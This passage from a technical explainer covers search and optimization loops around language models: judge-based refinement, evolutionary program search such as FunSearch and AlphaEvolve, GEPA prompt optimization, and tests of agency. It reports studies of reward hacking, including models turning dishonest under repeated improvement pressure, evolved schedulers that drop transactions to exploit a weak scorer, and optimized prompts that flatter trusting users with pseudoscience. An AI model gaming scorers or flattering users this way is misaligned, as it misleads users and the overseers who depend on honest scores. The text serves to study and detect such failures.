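Extra attempts alone can't explain the result. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent tries, its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a run would need about 67 independent tries to have a 2% chance of producing it, and the runs were much shorter. Each failure and each reflection changed what the model read next, which changed the probability of cheating. As in hill-climbing, the np bound therefore doesn't apply to the whole run.

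The experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. An honest model could not succeed at these tasks, and the loop kept prompting for improvement until the model acted dishonestly or the run ended. Reflection alone did not lead any model to rewrite the program that calculated its reward, the most extreme behaviour the experiment made possible. But real tasks are sometimes impossible as specified, for example when a file is missing, and a loop that responds to every honest failure with a request to try harder creates the same pressure to be dishonest.

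### Choosing the judge, the context and the number of rounds

An engineer who wants to keep the loop should first look for a signal from outside the model, even if it covers only part of the answer. For example, a critic can judge a report's argument while a program checks that the cited figures match the source. Wahi ran such loops for months on contracts and compliance documents, and in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lets a failed mechanical check overrule the judge's approval, but never the reverse. This rule protects only what the mechanical check covers.

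If the judge has to be a model, its error rates decide whether it helps. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, shows that a checking step raises reliability only if

(1 − p) · c · r > p · f · b

where c is the chance of catching an error, r the chance of then fixing it, f the chance of flagging a right answer, and b the chance that the unnecessary fix breaks it. This is Zhang's formula with R and H each split in two. Dastidar measured c at about 0.20 and r at about 0.75 in his company's spreadsheet product. At p = 0.95, such a checker repairs errors in 0.75% of cases. If it also flagged 5% of right answers and broke a fifth of those, it would spoil 0.95% and do more harm than good. In the actual product, which recalculates the spreadsheet with ordinary software, the checker broke nothing and rescued six tasks out of 400.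 When the model that had written the spreadsheet compared the results instead of a small, separately trained one, it rescued two. This is a company's preliminary test of its own product, with tiny numbers, but it points the same way as the other evidence for a separate judge.

The judge should start each round in a new conversation that contains the request, the criteria and the current draft. Without the earlier rounds, though, its feedback in round three may call for something it rejected in round two. Wahi's system keeps the author's history during retries so that earlier objections stay in the author's context, but he acknowledges that this is how a loop can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. He allows three attempts and then discards the change.

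Stopping after a small fixed number of rounds loses little. In Self-Refine, the average score for making programs faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, and the next two rounds together added 1.8. The human raters in the essay experiment also saw most of the improvement in the first round. It is also worth storing every draft, including the first, and having a judge that hasn't seen the history choose among them at the end. But that makes the judge part of the search. The offline judge in the essay experiment agreed with people when it didn't affect which essays were kept, and it may agree with them less when it does.

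An engineer can spot several warning signs without human raters. One is a score that climbs while the text barely changes. The engineer can test for this by resubmitting an unchanged draft as a revision. If its score rises, the judge is scoring later rounds higher regardless of the text. Another sign is a growing gap between the scores from the judge in the loop and those from a fresh copy of it, as in the essay experiment. A third is a critic that approves nearly everything, as ChatGPT did on mathematics. Such a critic adds computation without improving the answers. A fourth is a model that almost always revises. In a word-guessing game that Stav and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

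## Evolving populations of programs

A hill-climbing loop stores one answer, so it throws away a new idea whenever the idea's first version scores below the incumbent. Evolutionary search stores many answers. It keeps an archive of scored programs and repeats five steps:

1. Pick one or more programs from the archive, the *parents*, with a preference for high scores.
2. Put the parents' code into a prompt, often with their scores and other details.
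3. Ask the language model for a better program or for an edit to a parent.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Add it to the archive if it ran correctly.

Programmers evolved code this way long before language models existed, but they had to write by hand the rules for changing it, and good rules were hard to design. A language model has learned from a large amount of human code, so its changes often make sense and occasionally contain a useful idea. In the systems below, the model's weights stay fixed, as in Hill Sampling, and all the progress accumulates in the archive.

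An archive can still fill up with variations on one idea, because the search keeps choosing the highest-scoring programs as parents, and these tend to be related. Many systems therefore divide the archive into *islands*, groups of programs that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members.

### How FunSearch chooses parents

In FunSearch, the 2023 system by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, every island starts with a copy of the same simple program. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random and then two programs from it. It labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and the model continues the pattern by writing version 2. Prompts with two programs worked better than prompts with one, and adding more helped little.

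Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that earn identical scores on every test input. It picks a group at random, weighted by score with the rule from soft best-of-n, except that the temperature T changes. T falls steadily as the island gains programs, which shifts the choice further towards high-scoring groups, and then jumps back to its starting value. Within the chosen group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs.

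Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of these islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This limits the compute used on islands stuck at a local peak and leaves more for promising ones.

### A set of 512 points

FunSearch's best-known discovery concerns *cap sets*. There are 3⁸, or 6,561, lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With lists of two digits, for example, a cap set can't contain 00, 01 and 02 together, because the first digits add up to 0 and the second digits to 3, both multiples of 3. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set for each list length, but they know its exact size only for lists of up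 to six digits.

The researchers wrote a skeleton program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that assigns priorities, which at first gave every list the same priority. The score was the size of the finished set.

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members for eight digits, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a team would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of success, and someone who tried the method once would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

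FunSearch returned a short program that generates the 512 lists, so the researchers could read how it worked. The program's priorities depended partly on whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from the start and end of a list, and the researchers used this to work out an explicit construction by hand.

On a related problem, the researchers noticed that a winning program treated 12 positions as four groups of three, so they searched only for solutions with that kind of symmetry. The original search had raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

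### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch used about a million samples from a small, fast model to evolve a single function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's next system, reports that thousands of samples from stronger Gemini models can be enough to evolve whole files of code. The system's prompts include more background, and its scorer may run for hours and return several numbers. Its archive combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind.

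One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied recursively, that is, by treating a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and using the same method to multiply those. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which take six levels of recursion, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

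AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a numerical optimizer that searched for such methods. The successful version took 15 edits. The scorer measured the fewest multiplications an optimizer reached and the share of random starts that reached that number. The share could rise while the number of multiplications stayed the same, so the loop could select for partial progress. The system rounded the optimizer's numbers to whole or half values, so the result is exact.

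AlphaEvolve's version used complex numbers even for ordinary matrices. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system that allows division by two. It uses 204 additions and other simple operations besides the 48 multiplications.

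With a different scoring program, the same system improved Google's data centres. It evolved a short formula that ranks machines for each incoming job, using a simulator to score candidates on past workloads. Engineers tested the best formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it. It now recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

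In a more recent result, the system's contribution can be measured separately from that of people. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and theorists have spent decades lowering the known upper bound on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. An optimizer designed by people gave about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's edits to that optimizer gave the rest. The team then recomputed the bound in exact arithmetic, which would have exposed any rounding error that the search had exploited.

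### Simpler rivals

None of these discoveries proves that the archive was necessary. Novikov and colleagues tested this by always showing the model the initial program, and results were clearly worse on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. These were the only two problems in the test, and both came from the system's own developers.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. The second sampled programs independently and kept the best. The third worked in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the round-based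 method did so on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons.

How people stated the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

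### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each the same number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this gives evolution much more computation. An evolutionary prompt includes the program to edit and part of the archive, and both grow during a run, while an independent sample needs only the task description.

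The researchers replayed the logs of 600 runs, which covered five tasks and three evolutionary systems. OpenEvolve is a public imitation of AlphaEvolve, EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it goes. Each system made 40 runs of 200 proposals on each task, with GPT-5 mini as the generator. For comparison, they also drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

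An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used about as many tokens as six samples. Thirty million tokens is enough for about 6,000 samples at 5,000 tokens each, but only about 1,100 proposals at 27,000. On the same task, tokens per proposal differed by up to 1.9 times between evolutionary systems.

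Oved and colleagues then plotted each run's best score against the tokens it had used. For any token budget, they computed the expected best score from independent samples and from several evolutionary runs sharing the budget. They chose the number of runs that gave evolution its best result, which slightly favors evolution because a real user has to choose that number in advance.

In the table, a ratio above 1 means evolution scored higher. Each range covers the three systems, after the researchers removed programs that had cheated the scorer.

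| Task | Cost of one proposal, in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn: spread points in a triangle | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast: copy data between sites cheaply | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM: schedule requests to language models | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

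When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and sampling came out slightly ahead in one. Evolution won the other three by 23–28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Changing the unit of comparison mattered less than the paper's title suggests. With equal numbers of proposals, 11 of the 15 margins were already within 5%, and the change lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. It gave sampling about six times as many attempts, but these helped little because sampling's scores had nearly levelled off. The last doubling of samples raised the best score by 0% to 3.6%. The largest correction came from checking what the winning programs did.

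### Three transactions out of 300

Before the check, evolution's largest advantage over sampling was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high. The task is to order database transactions so that they finish quickly, and the score is 10⁶/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. There were three workloads of 100 transactions each. AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one transaction from each workload, for a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, for a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386.

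The scorer accepted the short schedule because it checked only whether the transactions were all different and correctly numbered, not whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program had used the same gap less obviously, by dropping about 45 transactions from one workload.

Oved and colleagues reran the programs from both evolution and sampling, and counted only those that scheduled everything. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Counting tokens would not have revealed the problem, because the search had found the exploit early and with few tokens.

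Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. A program that gets the top score with the exploit becomes the most likely parent. The prompt presents it to the model as a successful example to improve, so most of the model's edits keep the exploit, and each copy that enters the archive makes further copies more likely.

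FunSearch's selection rule shows how strong this effect can be, though the three systems here use other rules. Suppose 99 groups of legitimate programs score 1, one exploit scores 5, and the temperature T is 0.5. The exploit then becomes the parent 97% of the time. Islands slow the spread but don't stop it. With ten islands and FunSearch's four-hour resets, an exploit that starts on one island and outscores every legitimate program takes about four resets, or 16 hours, on average to reach all ten.

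*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same systems, found the exploit in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. At that rate, three runs would miss it about 85% of the time, and researchers in this field usually report one run and sometimes up to three. But anyone who runs the search 40 times and keeps the best program has about an 87% chance of getting the exploit.

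Two other scorers in the October study had flaws. Cloudcast's scorer calculated costs from figures that the program supplied, so a program could understate the cost of its plan. PRISM's scorer accepted a scheduler that answered only 2% of requests, and without a separate check such programs would have won in 22 of 120 runs. The researchers found no exploits in the two geometry tasks, whose scorers check the finished answer directly.

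### When a population is worth its cost

According to Oved and colleagues, Heilbronn differed from the other four tasks because editing a good program kept improving it for a long time. On those four, a fresh attempt was almost as good and much cheaper. The 15 edits behind AlphaEvolve's matrix result fit this explanation, since later edits built on earlier ones and a single fresh attempt was very unlikely to contain them all.

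They also warn that their comparison favours sampling. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, where the pool of independent samples ran out, but a full set of 40 evolutionary runs used 194 million on average. At the cutoff, evolution's scores were still rising and sampling's had nearly levelled off, so evolution's measured margins over sampling are lower bounds.

The results also depend on which model generates the programs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again won by 17–26% on Heilbronn and by 1–7% on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by 53–59% on Cloudcast, where the result with GPT-5 mini had been roughly a tie. All three are small or old models, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the strongest current models.

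An engineer can find out which case applies by running a small pilot on the actual task and model. The engineer first draws independent samples, which take little compute and provide a baseline, then spends the same number of tokens having the model edit the best few. If scores keep rising well past the baseline, an archive and islands may be worth adding, though the engineer should try plain hill-climbing from the best program first. If both approaches stop at about the same score, restating the problem or adding expert hints will probably help more than a more elaborate search.

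The pilot needs several runs, because a single run can give the wrong ranking. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve had the best average result from one run, but EvoX had the best result from 40 runs. Keeping the best of 40 also improved EvoX's expected score by 19%.

Generating fewer, better candidates may also be worth trying. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared OpenEvolve, which requests each program in a single call, with a system whose agents test and debug each program before submitting it. Both systems had 40 million tokens for circle packing, and the agent system produced fewer programs but scored higher.

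Whichever method performs best, the engineer should record each program's score and how much of the task it completed. Oved and colleagues had to rerun old programs to find out which had skipped transactions. A count of scheduled transactions beside each score would have revealed this during the search.

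## Searching for better prompts

An evolving archive can hold instructions as well as programs. Most products built on a language model put a *system prompt* before each user's request to specify the task, the format of the answer and anything else the developer wants. Prompt optimization searches for the system prompt that scores highest, without changing the generator's weights.

Best-of-n picks an answer to one request, and the choice affects nothing else. A search over prompts picks an instruction π that will precede every later request, so its target is an average over tasks x:

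J(π) = E_x [ average score of y, with y drawn from p(y | π, x) ]

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible response in each situation. A generator with a prompt is a policy, so a prompt search selects a policy rather than a single answer.

Suppose the shop from the first section optimizes its newsletter tool's prompt for predicted clicks, and the winning prompt includes the line "make the reader feel that something needs attention". If the generator then writes false alarms in 60% of its subject lines instead of 0.5%, the shop sends a false alarm in 60% of its newsletters, even though the tool draws only one subject line for each and runs no selection code. Best-of-50 with the old prompt sent false alarms at most 22% of the time. The np bound still holds, but p is now 120 times as large, so an estimate made under the old prompt no longer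 applies. However, the search produces a short prompt that anyone at the shop can read.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the best-known prompt optimizers, and the machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a starting prompt, a scorer and a set of example tasks. It uses some of the tasks to find faults and the rest, the validation set, to rank prompts. Each round has five steps:

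1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the generator with this prompt on a few tasks. Record its reasoning, its scores and any explanation from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show this record to a language model, the reflector, and ask it to diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score doesn't rise.
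5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to its first step, choosing which prompt to develop. Suppose prompt A solves the first six of eight validation tasks and prompt B solves only the last two. A rule that always picked the best prompt would never develop B. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one task, then drops any that another prompt matches on every task and beats on at least one. It picks from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so it would pick A 75% of the time and B 25%. In a test on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule improved on the starting prompts by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search.

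GEPA makes the prompts much longer. One tested system answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line that asked for a query. GEPA's version adds that the query should look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the query should name the region.

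### Against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
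| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO on average, and up to 19 points higher, with what the paper describes as up to 35 times fewer runs. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. The whole search there took 3,593 runs, about a seventh of GRPO's number. Neither method learned much on IFBench, where GEPA gained under two points and GRPO ended below the starting prompt. Across all six benchmarks, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO.

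GRPO clearly outperformed GEPA on AIME, possibly because a prompt can easily convey facts about a task, such as what the second search is for, but can't so easily make a model better at mathematics. An advantage of prompts is that they also work with other models. The prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 reached with prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

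GEPA uses most of its runs to score prompts on the validation set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reports variants that need 20 full validations instead of 30, with at least one variant leading on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. Counting whichever variant did best on each combination somewhat favors them in the comparison.

### A fault that no round noticed

GEPA can also make a prompt worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as the generator and Qwen3-8B as the reflector. The official GEPA starting prompt required two output fields, the final answer and then the working, so the generator had to commit to an answer before doing any working. The table gives accuracy in percent for this prompt, for a repaired version with the two fields swapped, and for a one-sentence prompt. VISTA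 is the paper's own optimizer.

| Starting prompt | No search | GEPA | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before working | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
| Working before answer | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
| One sentence | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |

Swapping two fields so that the generator wrote its reasoning before its answer raised accuracy by over 60 points, but GEPA never tried it. The reflector attributed the wrong answers to poor reasoning. Round after round, it added advice to work step by step, verify each calculation or break the problem into parts, but the generator kept writing its answer first. A stronger reflector, GPT-4o-mini, also failed to identify the field order as the problem, and accuracy ended at 23.43%.

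GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool, so it can return a worse prompt only if that prompt scored at least as high on the validation set. The ten-point drop therefore means that the validation scores were misleading too.

In VISTA, a model proposes three possible causes of the failures, usually from a list of common faults that the researchers wrote. It then writes a new prompt for each cause and tests all three. It occasionally restarts from a blank prompt. Without the list, accuracy fell to 22.97%, so nearly all the gain came from human knowledge of what tends to go wrong. The researchers knew about the field-order fault when they wrote the list, so the result doesn't show how well VISTA would handle a fault that nobody had foreseen. GEPA can sometimes improve on a bad starting prompt. It gained about five points over the defective prompt on AIME 2025 with GPT-4.1 mini as the generator,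 though that benchmark has only 30 problems.

### Prompts that were only lucky

A prompt can also win on the validation set by chance. Suppose a search compares k new prompts with the old one on n questions, and none of them is really better. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate that the best of them will still appear to gain about

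(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the old one's. In one of their runs, GEPA compared nine prompts on 100 questions with σ = 0.181, which gives a false gain of about 3.8 points. The winner's actual gain was 1.3 points, and on fresh questions it scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which they aren't, so it is only a rough guide. Halving the false gain takes four times as many questions.

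The experiments used two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflector. On 250 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. It gained nothing on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged, which is reasonable when the search finds nothing better. Another optimizer, SkillOpt, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the questions it used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones.

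Part of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came from the format of its answers. The winning prompt required exact values instead of decimals and a particular notation for multiple-choice answers, and the marking program had been rejecting correct answers in other forms. The longer prompt also adds tokens to every request. With Qwen, the total per answer rose by 63%.

### Exploits in plain English

A prompt search that optimizes a flawed score will find exploits, as the other searches do. When a loop revises essays to please a lenient judge, nothing in it records why the scores rose. In a prompt search, whatever the search has learned has to be in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, used this to expose exploits. They ran GEPA in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

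- *Hinted questions.* Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- *Targeted flattery.* Simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreement, but only with users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically.
- *Word chains.* The model linked words through common phrases and then criticised its own chain. A language model graded the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the reward.

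For targeted flattery, GEPA produced a prompt with a procedure for sorting users by their history. Its examples included a user who suspects that their tiles are tracking them. According to the prompt, the model should tell a sceptical user that there is no scientific evidence for this, and a trusting user that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that signal-blocking pouches will help.

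Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with models that reinforcement learning had trained on the same rewards. A large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Trained models with similar rates of hacking mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning, and in the flattery environment they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently. The choice of environments favours prompts in this comparison, because a model can exploit the reward in them without reasoning about it first. A model that has to plan a hack, as in many programming tasks, is more likely to reveal it in its reasoning.

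The researchers then had a language model delete the lines that described the exploit. The flawed reward went down, the reward for what they wanted went up, and hacking became rarer. Each search ends with a single prompt, so a person could do this editing instead. A developer can also use the prompt to repair the environment, for example by removing accidental hints from the questions before training a model on them.

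The method has several limits. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, though showing GEPA examples from a trained model narrowed the gap. Some exploits survived the deletions. In the hinted questions, one leftover line described the model as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script. When the hint was a fake grading script, this line made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the flattery environment, a leftover list of jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. And a prompt won't reveal an exploit that the model already uses without instruction. In an early version of the word chains, the model often skipped the self-criticism from the start, so no instruction to skip it was needed.

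A readable prompt can also have an effect that no reader would predict. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score inverted, so it searched for prompts that lowered accuracy while keeping everything needed to solve the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling it in. Gradient-guided searches can produce prompts that no human can read.

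Forbidding hacking in the prompt does not fully prevent it either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on single-player games, such as Wordle, with deliberate loopholes. The models sometimes hacked even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

### Prompts that are stricter than the task

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses the term *prompt hacking* for something milder. The paper's optimizer, also called PrefPO, repeatedly takes two prompts from a pool and has a language model judge which one's output better meets a written list of criteria. A model then rewrites the losing prompt. The judge sees only the outputs, so a prompt can't win by describing itself well.

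They tested it on 148 writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a maximum length. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 tries, and the search optimized a separate prompt for each. A prompt counted as hacking if it restricted the form of the output more than the rules did, in a way that made passing more likely. For example, the prompt might set a limit of 200 words when the task allowed 300, or ask for exactly 65 sentences when the task required at least 50. Restrictions on content didn't count, and neither did those that followed logically from a rule, such as banning "cat" when the letter c was forbidden. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and the majority decided.

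| Prompts | Judged to be hacking | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Average length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 0% (by selection) | 1 |
| TextGrad, a rival optimizer | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

The 12.8% rate for the original prompts shows that the category is blurry. The judge flagged one of them because it required an answer in English, which the criteria didn't mention. No person checked the judge's verdicts, and PrefPO's developers made the comparison, so the gap between the two optimizers is more reliable than either figure.

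An answer of 190 words satisfies a 300-word limit, so most of these prompts don't cheat in the way the flattery prompt does. A careful human writer might leave a similar margin. But the prompts also rule out good answers. One of TextGrad's, for a short poem with a fixed last line, ran to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters, none of which the task prohibited. The pass rate can't measure that loss. Someone reviewing an optimized prompt can catch such rules by asking, for each line, which part of the original task requires it.

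## Testing whether the whole system behaves as an agent

An optimized prompt keeps shaping a product's answers after the search that found it has ended. Other search loops run indefinitely, sending messages and using the responses to choose the next ones. The generator's weights stay fixed in both cases, so examining the generator alone can't settle whether the whole system behaves as an agent. Researchers have proposed several criteria for agency, and most of them suggest an experiment engineers can run on the whole system.

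### Trying many options or acting once

In *Selection vs Control*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A *selection* process can try any option, gets a score for each one it tries, and outputs only its final choice. A *control* process follows a single path through the world, and each action affects which options remain. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several routes and then choose the best.

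Picking the best of 100 subject lines is selection, because the 99 rejected lines reach nobody. The shop can't take the newsletter back once it is sent, so sending it is control. Chess programs also combine the two, searching through many moves before playing one they can't take back. Demski points out that the inner search can do only as well as its model of the world, while how good the controller is depends on real consequences. For the newsletter tool, predicted clicks measure the selection and real clicks measure the control.

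The mix of selection and control depends on the resources needed to test an option. If testing takes none, a program can test every option and return the best. If the only way to test an option is to carry it out, the process is pure control. A shop that tests ten email subject lines on small groups of customers is somewhere in between. In *bandit problems*, a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown and noisy payoffs. Demski counts these as control. Every pick has a real payoff, so the learner has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating the best one so far.

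With real customers, earlier picks change later payoffs, which doesn't happen in a bandit problem. Suppose a newsletter line that raises a false alarm gets 9% of subscribers to click and makes 2% of them unsubscribe, while an honest line gets 3% to click and makes nobody unsubscribe. A loop that compares lines by click rate will send a false alarm every week. Its total clicks will stay ahead of what the honest line would have earned for about 140 weeks, by which time 94% of the subscribers will have left. The loop doesn't account for this loss because it scores each newsletter separately.

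Demski doesn't formally define selection and control, and suspects they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. An engineer can still use the distinction by counting how many outputs were only scored and how many affected somebody.

### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

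Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse reaches the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If someone swaps the two cheese probabilities, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch.

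The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, for instance over repeated trials. If someone moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse will not react even though it is an agent.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and regard the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They consider this an insight rather than a defect of the definition, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

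A best-of-100 loop with a fixed click predictor resembles the thermostat. If customers stop responding to exclamation marks, the loop keeps choosing outputs that contain them. If the shop refits the predictor to real clicks each month, the choices change after the next refit, so the loop and the refitting together pass the test. The result depends on how long the tester waits and which parts of the system the tester includes.

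Kenton and colleagues show that this can overturn a safety argument. A content recommender that maximizes clicks may push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed scoring the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, as they commonly do, then a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Under the definition, the system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The shop's click predictor was fitted to past mailings, so replacing real clicks with predicted ones doesn't make the newsletter tool passive either.

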